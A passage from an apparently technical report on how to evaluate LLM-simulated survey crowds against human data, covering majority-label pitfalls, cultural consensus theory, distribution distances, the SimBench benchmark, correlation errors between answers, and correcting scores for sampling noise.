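"Always no" agrees with people about twice as often, yet it scores lower against the majority labels. It gets almost no credit for the 45% who answer "no" on the four close items, and a near-unanimous item counts no more than a close one. This particular reversal appears only with around 130 raters per item, which is common in opinion surveys but rare in labelling projects. With three raters per item, the majority on the close items is often "no", and "always no" still wins by about two to one.

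Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which majority labels from as few as three raters reverse the ranking of two systems. In 35% of their items, 90% of people say "yes", and in the rest 30% do. A system that always answers "yes" agrees with 51% of individual answers, and one that always answers "no" agrees with 49%. Against three-person majorities, the scores are 48% and 52%, and the gap widens as panels grow. The two systems were nearly tied on individual answers, so a slight distortion was enough to reverse their order. When one system has a large lead in agreement with individuals, labels from three or five raters are much less likely to hide it.

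### CrowdLLM's results under five rules

Lin and colleagues' results on the two labelling tasks show how much the rule matters. The table gives the mean absolute error in points on the rating scale, and lower is better. Persona prompting describes a different person to the language model each time. Self-consistency prompting repeats the same question with some randomness and takes the majority answer.

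| Task and crowd | Mean | Median | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, CrowdLLM | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Offensiveness, persona prompting | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Question difficulty, CrowdLLM | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| Question difficulty, self-consistency | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

CrowdLLM's error on offensiveness is about a third smaller than persona prompting's under majority-vote aggregation, but 45% larger under Dawid–Skene. The same reversal occurs on question difficulty, with a clear margin in each direction. Lin and colleagues write only that CrowdLLM is notably better "under most of the aggregation methods", which is true but doesn't explain why it does worse under Dawid–Skene.

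One likely cause is a shortage of data. Standard Dawid–Skene treats the five points of a scale as unrelated categories and estimates a five-by-five table of error rates for each rater. Each table has 20 free parameters, but the workers in the difficulty study gave only about ten ratings each. The human side of the comparison has even less data, because the held-out fifth of the workers gave on average only about 1.7 ratings per comment and 0.9 per reading question. The "consensus" on many items is therefore one person's answer, which leaves Dawid–Skene no agreement between raters to estimate error rates from.

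The variety among CrowdLLM's participants probably contributes too. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD give much the same label when nearly all participants agree, and the prompted crowds' errors differ by at most 0.27 points across these three rules. CrowdLLM's errors differ by 0.57 points on offensiveness and 0.86 on difficulty. A rule that weights participants by estimated reliability may give more weight to a few simulated people whose answers agree by chance, as it did with Ann and Bob.

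Even the good majority-vote result depends on the error measure. Root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more, is 1.10 for CrowdLLM on offensiveness and 1.16 for persona prompting, so most of the lead disappears. CrowdLLM's mean absolute error of 0.43 and root-mean-square error of 1.10 would fit a crowd that gets the label exactly right on about 85% of comments and misses by nearly three points on the others. Misses that large are serious on a scale from 1 to 5, and they can't be seen from the mean absolute error alone.

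### What a consensus label leaves out

CrowdLLM and self-consistency prompting are almost level by the mean on question difficulty, at 0.65 and 0.68, but the spread of their answers differs much more. Lin and colleagues' measure of distance from the human distribution is 0.74 for CrowdLLM and 1.01 for self-consistency prompting.

An identity that Lin and colleagues use in their own proofs explains how a crowd with too little variety can do so well:

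squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of its participants − variance of their answers

Suppose the human mean is 3. If every simulated participant answers 3, the average squared error of their answers and the variance are both 0. If half answer 1 and half answer 5, both are 4. The crowd's average equals the human mean in either case, so a score based on that average is the same whether the participants all agree or are completely split.

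From this identity, Lin and colleagues derive a theorem that a more diverse crowd makes a smaller collective error if the other terms stay fixed. That condition is hard to meet, because spreading the participants evenly around the same average raises both terms on the right by the same amount and leaves the collective error unchanged. When varied profiles improved CrowdLLM's mean answers, they did so by bringing the average closer to the human one. A less varied crowd with the same average would have scored the same.

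Some evaluators drop the items on which raters disagree because they consider only the remaining labels trustworthy. This usually raises the synthetic crowd's score without any change to the crowd. Suppose half of a set of comments are clear, with 95% of people on one side, and half are contested, with a 60/40 split. A synthetic crowd matches the population's majority on 98% of the clear comments and 50% of the contested ones, for an overall score of 74%. If the evaluator keeps only the comments on which five raters all agree, about 77% of the clear comments remain but only 9% of the contested ones, and the crowd's score rises to about 93%.

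People may still disagree about the comments that pass the filter. One in ten of these comments is contested but happened to get five raters who agreed, and for about one in nine of those, the unanimous label is the minority view. Omar and colleagues warn that when researchers are studying disagreement, requiring high agreement may remove the variation they want to measure. A filtered score can still describe performance on clear cases, provided the evaluator reports how many items the filter removed and how the crowd did on them.

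### When a consensus is the right target

A consensus label is a good reference if the real decision uses the same rule. If a platform lets three moderators vote on each comment, the reference should be a three-person majority, because labels from one rater or from a hundred would reflect a different procedure. In Resnick and colleagues' example, 90% of people say "yes" to some items and 30% to others. Always answering "no" would match such a panel's decisions more often, even though always answering "yes" agrees with slightly more people.

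Elections and budget votes also combine answers by a fixed rule. In the Zurich vote, CrowdLLM's totals are off by an average of 4.0 votes per project. Choosing at random gives an error of 5.0, and the prompted crowds are off by 10 to 12 because they concentrate their votes on a few projects. The 36 held-out ballots give each project an average of only 7.5 votes, so even the smallest error is more than half of that average. A city would care more about which projects get funded, so the list of funded projects is a better reference for it than the vote counts.

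Training and testing other AI systems can also require a single target, and Omar and colleagues defend consensus on this ground. A developer who trains a model to grade answers needs one grade per answer, and so needs what the raters have in common more than their individual differences. They caution that individual people disagree with the majority label too, so a model's score means little without knowing how well a person would score. Because a consensus also requires some agreement among raters, they advise using their own test, which checks whether a language model can replace one of several raters, only if Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That threshold is low, and a dataset that meets it may still contain many items on which people are deeply divided.

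### Testing for a shared answer key

Some questions have answers that depend on what a community shares, rather than on facts of nature or private opinion. A plant's name in a given language is correct because the speakers share it, and one speaker can be wrong about it. For questions like these, the consensus is the true answer rather than a substitute for it.

Anthropologists face this situation when they study a culture whose answers they do not know. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method for it that is now called cultural consensus theory. Like Dawid–Skene, it estimates the answers and each person's knowledge together, but it also checks whether a shared answer key exists. The theory assumes that all informants draw on the same key, that they answer independently of one another, and that the proportion of answers each informant knows stays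 the same throughout the questionnaire.

Let Dᵢ be informant *i*'s competence, meaning the probability that the informant knows an answer and does not have to guess. With *L* options per question, two informants match if both know the answer, or by luck if at least one of them guesses:

chance that *i* and *j* match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/*L*

For true-or-false questions, doubling the share of matching answers and subtracting 1 therefore gives an estimate of DᵢDⱼ, the product of two people's competences. This requires no answer key. In a trial with general-knowledge questions, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40, or 85%, which gives an estimate of 0.70. One pair is not enough to estimate each person's competence separately, but three people are enough because they form three pairs. The 41 students in the trial formed 820 pairs.

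The competences then serve as weights. If an informant with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and one with 0.2 says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is 86%. If both say "true", it is 93%.

Romney and colleagues could test the method because general-knowledge questions have known answers. The competences they estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those based on the real answer key, and the method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It missed only the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students wrongly believed. With only four students, two of them weak, it recovered 37 answers.

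If informants share a key, a single quantity per person should explain the whole pattern of matches. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying causes behind many correlations, can test this. The first factor should be positive for everyone and several times as large as the second. In the trial, the first two had sizes of 13.95 and 2.71. If half the informants followed one key and half followed an unrelated one, people would match perfectly within each half and only by chance across the halves, and the analysis would find two equally large factors. If the second key were the exact opposite of the first, the analysis would find one large factor, positive for one half and negative for the other. Both cases would fail the check, but Dawid–Skene would still produce a label for every item.

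Passing the check does not establish that the common key is true, because a group can share a mistake, as the *Spartacus* question shows. Romney and colleagues also restrict the theory to shared beliefs and exclude "idiosyncratic preferences". A strong first factor in ratings of jokes could show that most of the audience has similar taste, but it would not make a person who dislikes the jokes incompetent. A small group with its own key may have too few members to produce a visible second factor. Simulated participants cannot replace the informants, because they usually share one language model and so do not answer independently.

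The formal theory also covers only categorical answers, though the later overview *Cultural consensus theory* describes an informal version with fewer assumptions. The same people must have answered enough of the same questions, which is not true of the offensiveness ratings behind CrowdLLM. Each worker rated about 50 of the 1,500 comments. If the comments were assigned at random, two workers would have fewer than two in common on average, far too few to tell how often they agree. To justify a consensus label for offensiveness with this theory, an evaluator would have to give one group the same few dozen comments. Asking them what their community considers offensive would also help, since that question could have a shared answer even if their personal reactions differ.

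## The distribution of human decisions as the reference

A majority label is the same whether people split 60/40 or 95/5. An evaluator can preserve that difference by using the whole response distribution as the reference. A synthetic crowd then scores well on an item only if each answer is about as common among its participants as among people. The evaluator does not have to decide which answer is right or which raters are more reliable, and dissenting answers count towards the score.

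Human and synthetic decisions have to be compared item by item. Suppose every human rater calls one comment offensive and another harmless, and every simulated rater gives the opposite answers. Half the answers in each group are "offensive", so the pooled distributions match although every simulated answer is wrong. Computing a distance for each item and then averaging the distances avoids this problem.

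### Four distances on one five-point scale

Suppose 100 people rate how offensive a comment is from 1 to 5, and three synthetic crowds rate it too.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Crowd A | 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Crowd B | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Crowd C | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Crowd A gives a 2 where 20% of people give a 1. Crowd B gives a 5 where 15% of people give a 1. Crowd C never uses the top rating and gives a 4 instead.

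Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so it is 0.20 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move. A's misplaced answers would each move one step, which gives 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. B's would each move four steps, which gives 0.15 × 4 = 0.60.

Kullback–Leibler divergence works with ratios of shares. With *p* for the people's shares and *q* for the crowd's, it is

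KL(*p*‖*q*) = sum over all answers *a* of *p(a)* × ln(*p(a)*/*q(a)*)

For crowd A this is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.176. The other three ratings add nothing, because each has the same share in both distributions and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Swapping *p* and *q* gives a different number.

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their mean, *m*: ½KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½KL(*q*‖*m*). With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

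| Measure | Crowd A | Crowd B | Crowd C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | C, B, A |
| Wasserstein | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | C, A, B |
| KL(*p*‖*q*), people first | 0.176 | 0.116 | infinite | B, A, C |
| KL(*q*‖*p*), crowd first | 0.146 | 0.125 | 0.139 | B, C, A |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.043 | B, A, C |

The five rows contain four different rankings of the three crowds. Crowd C ranks best by total variation and Wasserstein distance, and worst by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

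### Choosing a distance

Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales, such as star ratings, because it treats a 4 in place of a 5 as a smaller error than a 1 in place of a 5. It assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, but the raters may not have seen them that way. If the options have no order, as with the 24 projects in the Zurich vote, total variation or Jensen–Shannon is the better choice.

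KL(*p*‖*q*) is infinite for crowd C because 10% of people give a 5 and the crowd gives none, so the formula divides by zero. Evaluators often avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the size of that number then affects the result. Setting crowd C's share of 5s to 0.1% gives a KL(*p*‖*q*) of 0.39, while setting it to 0.0001% gives 1.08.

If the human distribution comes first, Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when the crowd leaves out answers that people give. If the crowd's distribution comes first, it is large when the crowd gives answers that people rarely or never give. A crowd that unanimously answers 2 has an infinite divergence in the first order and a divergence of 1.20 in the second. The human distribution should therefore come first if the concern is missing minority views. With the crowd's distribution first, a small human sample can distort the result. If 10%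 of a population would choose a 5, there is a 35% chance that none of ten raters does, and any simulated 5 then makes the divergence infinite.

Some evaluators instead use a chi-square test to check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The result depends on the number of people as well as the distance. Crowd B's Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.029 is only 4% of the maximum, but a sample of 100 people like the one above would be very unlikely if crowd B's shares were the true ones. The chi-square statistic is 24, and anything above 9.5 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 people in the same proportions, the statistic would be 4.8 and the difference would not be significant. Even a perfect simulator shows some distance from a finite human sample, so both raw distances and significance tests need to be reported with the sample size.

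Expert surveys often have few respondents. For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) recruited six professionals from security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks, and had six language models simulate them. The researchers also tried to reproduce the published results of larger surveys. The models answered consistently across runs, but their answers varied less than the experts' and clustered near the middle of the scale.

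Part of the missing variation may come from combining repeated answers. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend running each model ten times and taking the median for ratings and the most common answer for categories. A median of ten answers varies less than a single answer, and each real expert answered only once. An evaluator comparing spreads should use single simulated answers, or at least check that they give the same result as the combined ones.

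### SimBench

Most studies of simulated opinion use their own questions and their own distance measure, so their results are hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format and tests 45 language models on them. The human participants came from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask what people would do in a moral dilemma or a gamble, and others ask them to describe themselves or to judge a joke. A few datasets contain factual questions, where the model has to predict how many people choose each answer, including the wrong ones.

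One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions, each with the answers of all participants in the dataset. The other has 6,343 test cases about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, drawn from five large surveys. For this second part, Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ noticeably.

The score compares the model with a uniform guess, *u*, which gives every option the same share:

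score = 100 × (1 − TV(*p*, *q*)/TV(*p*, *u*))

TV is total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the offensiveness example, a uniform guess puts 20% on each rating and is 0.20 away from the people's answers. Crowd A therefore scores 0, crowd B 25 and crowd C 50. A crowd that unanimously answers 2 is 0.70 away and scores −250. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance of the uniform guess over the whole dataset, because the formula above fails on questions where people are evenly split.

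This score ignores the order of the options. Crowd A does no better than a uniform guess by total variation, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.20, compared with 0.60 for the uniform guess. On rating scales, a model may therefore get no credit on SimBench even if all its errors are near misses.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means that it was about 59% as far from the human answers as a uniform guess, which assumes that every answer is equally common. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 34 and 35. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which means that they were further from the human answers than a uniform guess.

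These scores are from October 2025. More capable models released since then may well do better, because scores rose steadily with model size and had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Extended reasoning did not help. A variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that used it scored 39.46, slightly less than the ordinary version.

Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the match with human decisions on questions where most people agree and worsened it where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which makes models better at doing what the prompt asks but also concentrates their answers on fewer options. A synthetic crowd that unanimously chooses the majority's answer is 0.05 away from the human distribution if 95% of people choose that answer, but 0.45 away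 if 55% do. An average over many questions can hide this difference.

### How to get a distribution out of a model

Hu and colleagues obtained the distributions differently for tuned and untuned models, so the two sets of scores differ in method as well as in training. For untuned models, they used token probabilities, the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter as the next piece of text. For tuned models, they asked the models to state percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", because they had found that these matched people much better than token probabilities did. They therefore tested each type of model with the method that suited it.

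A third way is repeated sampling, in which the operator asks the question many times and counts the answers. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Suppose a model assigns 60% to "offensive" and 40% to "not offensive". At a temperature of 1, repeated answers will split about 60/40. At 0.2 they will split about 88/12 (in proportion to 0.6⁵ and 0.4⁵), and at 0 every answer will be "offensive". The model and prompt stay the same, but the distance from a human 60/40 split rises from about 0 to 0.28 and then to 0.40.

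Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models each question ten times per simulated person at a temperature of 0.2. Two of the models gave almost the same answers on every run. At such settings, nearly all the variety in a synthetic crowd has to come from the profiles.

Stated percentages describe a population without simulating anyone in it. A model that writes "70% yes" may be approximating a poll result from its training data, but there are no participants whose other answers one could look up. SimBench's best scores therefore measure how well models describe groups. Earlier research cited by Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that models are better at this than at producing a crowd of individuals.

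*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* reports that minor changes in prompt wording also altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Stability has improved since, but stable answers can still differ from human ones. A blog post by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), *Consistently Wrong*, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic ones. The synthetic samples came to reproduce one another better than they reproduced the human samples.

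Adding simulated participants does not solve this problem either. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error of one approach only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger crowd estimates the model's answers more precisely, but the remaining error comes from the model itself. The same report, published by Verasight, found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight again has a commercial interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible because models are trained on many reports of presidential approval ratings and few about questions that nobody has polled.

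### Errors within groups

A synthetic crowd can closely match a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Suppose 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans support a proposal, and the two groups are equally large. If the crowd has 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in favour, overall support is 60% in both the population and the crowd, although the crowd is off by 14 points in each group.

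Smith found that Pew's digital twins exaggerated group differences, which is an error of this kind. Such errors are a reason to calculate the distance separately for each group, since a national average gives a small group little weight.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and with a baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. In the example, this baseline would assign 60% support to both parties and be off by 6 points for each, less than half the crowd's error. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than this baseline. The models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities, and for people with little education, low incomes or no work, than for other groups.

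However, Ratto found that models shrink group differences on some topics instead of exaggerating them, and that they seldom identify which groups differ most. A single correction, such as pulling all groups towards the average, would therefore help on some questions and hurt on others. The baseline needs a human survey to supply the average, but an operator who has one could use that average for every group and often do better than by asking a model to play each group.

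### Answers that belong together

A synthetic crowd can match the distribution of human answers on every question and still misrepresent how answers go together. Suppose half of a city's voters support a new tram line, half support a later closing time for bars, and the two opinions are unrelated, so a quarter of voters support both. If half of the simulated voters support both proposals and the other half oppose both, the crowd still has 50% support for each proposal, so the distance on each question is 0. But it contains twice as many people who support both, so a party proposing both would overestimate support for its whole programme.

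Bang and colleagues found a milder form of this error in practice. They gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people from three American surveys and compared the models' answers with those people's real ones. In the synthetic samples, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human samples, and party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Real Democrats and Republicans often disagree with their own party about particular issues, but the simulated ones did so too rarely.

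The most recent commercial model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme. It was tested on only one of the surveys and answered all of a participant's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that stronger models alone will solve the problem.

Bang and colleagues then adjusted the synthetic answers so that each question had the same distribution as in the human data. On one survey, the excess correlation between unrelated issues fell only from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen, an open model, and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for Google's Gemma. After such an adjustment, the distance between the synthetic and human distributions on each question does not measure the quality of the simulation, because the adjustment makes it small regardless of what the synthetic participants are like.

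Raising the temperature, asking for mixed opinions or adding life stories also weakened the correlations, mostly because participants answered more randomly. Random answers make overly linked opinions look more independent, so the extra noise would have looked like an improvement in a test of correlations alone. But random answers also make participants unreliable. When Bang and colleagues questioned Qwen's participants twice, the answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as those of real people asked again after ten days.

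Their own method instead gives each participant stable traits: a level of political engagement, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and, for some issues, a view to the left or right of other people with similar politics. Less engaged participants deviate more often, in line with research on real voters. The method draws these traits at random without using any individual's survey answers, but it does use overall and by-party results from a separate part of the survey.

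The correlation error below measures how far the synthetic correlations between questions are from the human ones. The figures are for Qwen on one survey. "Sharpened" means the answers were made more consistent.

| Participants | Correlation error | Stability compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods, best settings | 1.46–1.87 | 33–59% |
| Other methods, sharpened | 2.24–2.54 | close to human |
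| Bang and colleagues' method | 1.68 | 95% |
| A second human sample | 1.10 | – |

The new method has roughly the same correlation error as the others. It does better only when participants also have to repeat their answers about as reliably as people do. It still does much worse than a second human sample.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, checked whether a synthetic survey supports the same conclusions as a human one. They took a survey of 263 employees in Lithuania, with 68 questions about work, and gave 37 language models the profiles of real respondents. Their overall score combines six properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the differences between demographic groups. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the people it imitated scored 0.89.

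A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model, did just as well, scoring 0.82 when fitted to other employees' answers. It estimates how often people give each answer and how strongly answers to different questions are correlated, then generates artificial respondents with the same properties. Unlike a language model, it needs human answers to the same questionnaire. But a company that already has a few hundred answers and wants to add artificial ones has little reason to pay for a language model.

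The synthetic data also differed from the human data in serious ways that the overall score does not reflect. A simple classifier could distinguish the synthetic questionnaires from the human ones almost perfectly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a statistical model on synthetic answers and used it to predict real employees' responses. Its predictions were worse than giving everyone the average (an *R*² of −0.14), while those of a model trained on human answers were better than the average (0.28). On four of seven possible chains of influence, such as one attitude affecting performance through another, the synthetic data showed a significant effect where the human data showed none. The human sample was small, three-quarters female and collected during the first COVID-19 lockdown, so the exact figures may not carry over to other surveys.

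### Matching individuals and matching the population

A synthetic crowd has the right distribution of answers if every participant answers as the corresponding real person did, but partial improvements in matching individuals can make the distribution less accurate. Huang and Lee tested this with 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Three models received six facts about each person and predicted how safe that person thought vaccines were and how much confidence they had in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety.

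On the first question, 70% of people agreed that vaccines were safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Even so, it matched individuals' answers best of the three models, with a weighted kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash matched individuals less well but came closer to the overall distribution, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.38 against Claude's 0.56. An evaluator would therefore pick Claude over Gemini if the reference were individual answers, but Gemini if it were the distribution.

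Huang and Lee then changed the prompt by moving party affiliation within the profile and replacing a casual description with a formal survey record. Agreement with individuals rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, though only seven increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On the question about oversight, the formal style raised Claude's weighted kappa by 0.046 on average but made its distribution fit worse. The other two models did not show this conflict, so it is a risk to check for but does not always occur.

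Kappa increased even though Claude's average squared error against people's answers rose slightly. The same happened in seven of the other 22 comparisons where kappa improved. Weighted kappa compares the squared errors with those one would expect from the average and spread of the two sets of answers, so it can go up when predictions become more varied, even if the errors don't shrink.

The conflict also has a more basic cause. A unanimous crowd can match individuals most often and still have the wrong distribution, as with the ten readers of the comment. Conversely, shuffling the answers of a crowd with a perfect distribution among its participants would leave the distribution perfect, but some Democrats would give Republicans' answers and some young people would give pensioners' answers. The conflict disappears if each participant can state probabilities and the evaluator uses a proper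 scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true distribution.

Huang and Lee's statistical benchmark used the same six facts as the language models but also learned from other respondents' answers. Its weighted kappa was higher than every language model's on both questions, and its distributions were closer to the real ones, with Wasserstein distances of 0.16 and 0.08. Some of these leads were within sampling error. Like the Gaussian copula, it was a simple method that did well with a modest amount of human data.

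### When a description is the goal

An accurate distribution describes what people think, but it does not justify following either the majority or the minority. If 60% of readers find a comment offensive, a synthetic crowd that splits 60/40 describes them correctly. Whether a platform should remove the comment also depends on its rules, who is hurt and how much it values free expression. Some of the 40% may have good reasons for their view and others may be prejudiced, and the distribution includes both. A moderation system that copied the distribution would remove six out of ten identical comments and leave four up, which few people would want.

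Budget votes raise a related problem, because even a perfect prediction of how residents would vote does not give them a say in the result. Pew Research Center, which interviews only real people, argues that polls give the public a voice in politics and business. A simulation could in principle produce the same percentages, but residents could reasonably object if the city treated its output as their decision without asking them.

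These objections matter much less when the user wants to know what people think and will make the decision on other grounds. A health agency planning a vaccination campaign needs to know how common each doubt is, including doubts based on false beliefs, so a crowd that gave only medically correct answers would be useless. A teacher preparing a lesson may also want to know which wrong answers are popular on factual questions like those in SimBench, though a student looking up the answer does not.

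The purpose also determines how much of the distribution has to be right. A pilot study may need only the direction of an effect, which the models in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study generally reproduced. A researcher calculating how many people to recruit also needs realistic variation, because answers that vary too little would make the required sample look too small. Someone who wants to replace the human survey also needs the differences between groups and the relationships between answers to be right.

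## How sampling error in the human data limits every score

A synthetic crowd could reproduce a population's opinions exactly and still score poorly, because evaluators compare it with only a sample of people. Suppose 60% of a population finds a comment offensive and a simulator's answers split 60/40. A random sample of ten people will split 6/4 only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they will split 7/3, 5/5 or further from 60/40, and the simulator's total variation distance from them will be at least 0.10. The distance averages 0.12 over all possible samples of ten. This average is the noise floor, the error that even a perfect simulator would show against a finite sample.

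### How high the floor is

If a share *p* of the population would choose an option, the share choosing it in a sample of *n* people has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In all but very small samples, the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or about 80% of it. Total variation distance is half the sum of these errors over all the options, which gives

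noise floor ≈ sum over all options of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(2π*n*))

With five equally popular options, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for each, and the sum is 2/√(2π*n*). The last column of the table shows how far apart two separate samples of *n* people would be. This distance is √2 times as large because both samples contain sampling error.

| People per item (*n*) | Perfect simulator against the sample | Two human samples against each other |
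|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many people. The formula gives slightly high values for small samples, and the exact figure for ten people is 0.24. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) uses the same formula and finds it at most 4% too high for samples of 20 or more.

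The floor is also higher when people disagree more. With ten raters, it is 0.12 for a comment that splits the population 60/40 and 0.06 for one that splits it 95/5. A simulator that is equally accurate on both comments will therefore score worse on the 60/40 one.

### Correcting a score for noise

The most direct remedy is to recruit a second human sample of the same size and measure its distance from the first. If the synthetic crowd is much further from the first sample than the second sample is, sampling error cannot explain the whole gap. A synthetic crowd that is as close as the second sample may still be wrong, because a model that states percentages has no sampling error of its own. In the example, two groups of ten people are 0.17 apart on average. A model that states 70/30 is ten percentage points off the true split, yet its average distance from ten people is 0.14, so it appears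 more accurate than a second group of people. Drawing ten simulated answers from the model makes the comparison fairer and raises the model's average distance to about 0.19.

Evaluators without a second sample can estimate the floor and subtract it from the score. The corrected score is right on average for a perfect simulator but too low for a bad one. The table shows four crowds judged against ten people from the 60/40 population.

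| Crowd's answers | True distance | Average measured distance | After subtracting 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

When a crowd is far from the population, sampling error moves the human result towards the crowd about as often as away from it, so the effects cancel. Only a crowd close to the population has its distance inflated by the full floor. Subtracting the floor doesn't change the order of crowds scored on the same items and against the same raters. But it cannot restore the true ten-point gap between the first two crowds, which is only two points in the measurement.

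Squared distance allows an exact correction, because the errors simply add their variance to it:

corrected squared distance = sum of (*p̂* − *q*)² − sum of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1)

Here *p̂* is the share of people in the sample who chose an option, and *q* is the crowd's share. The correction is exact only on average, so single items can come out negative. If ten people split 6/4 and the crowd answers 60/40, the corrected squared distance is −0.053. Evaluators should keep such values because they offset the items on which the measured distance is too large. But a squared distance has no simple meaning, unlike the share of answers that would have to change.

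Subtracting an estimated floor is also a weak basis for a significance test. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether fast image generators keep the habits of the slower ones they replace, such as the colour of a car when the prompt names none. In simulated pairs of identical sources with 64 labels each, uncorrected total variation distance showed a difference in 98% of cases. Subtraction cut the average error from 0.197 to 0.008, but the false alarm rate was still 56%.

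Cross-fitting, another of their methods, brought it down to 5%. It uses one half of the sample to identify which categories gained and which lost, measures those changes on the other half, and then swaps the halves. Noise in the second half is equally likely to raise or lower the measured difference, so it averages out. The same procedure would work with human raters, but it needs a lot of data. It detected 92% of real differences with 64 labels per source and only 75% with 32.

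A score also needs an interval showing how much it might change with other data. Evaluators often use the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculates the score each time. Redrawing the items shows how much the score might change with other questions, and redrawing the raters shows how much it might change with other people. A claim about new questions and new people requires both. Each rater's answers should be redrawn together, because a strict rater is strict on every item.

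Redrawing raters adds sampling noise to a distance that already contains some. For example, a crowd that splits 60/40 is at distance 0 from a panel that split 6/4, but its average distance from panels redrawn from those ten people is 0.12. The interval therefore also needs a correction, which is easiest to make with the squared distance.

### Small groups and small panels

An uncorrected floor can produce false findings. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight language models how 1,000 hypothetical Americans with one, two or three given traits, such as Black Republicans, would answer questions from 15 rounds of a Pew survey panel. They compared the results with every real group of at least 20 respondents. GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the real groups rose from 0.212 with one trait to 0.238 with two and 0.269 with three, as if the model simulated more specific groups less accurately.

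But groups with more traits are smaller, so their human data is noisier. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos split each real group of at least 40 people into random halves, the distance between the halves also rose as traits were added, from 0.079 to 0.120 and then 0.147. They conclude that the model's error hardly changes once this noise is taken into account. However, the split-half distance overstates the noise in the model's scores. Each half has only half the people, and both halves contain sampling error, so the distance is about twice what a perfect simulator would show against the whole group. Subtracting half of it from the model's error leaves a small increase, from 0.17 to 0.20. Sampling error therefore explains much of the rise. It may explain all of it, because the model's scores also include groups of 20 to 39 people, which are noisier than the groups that were split.

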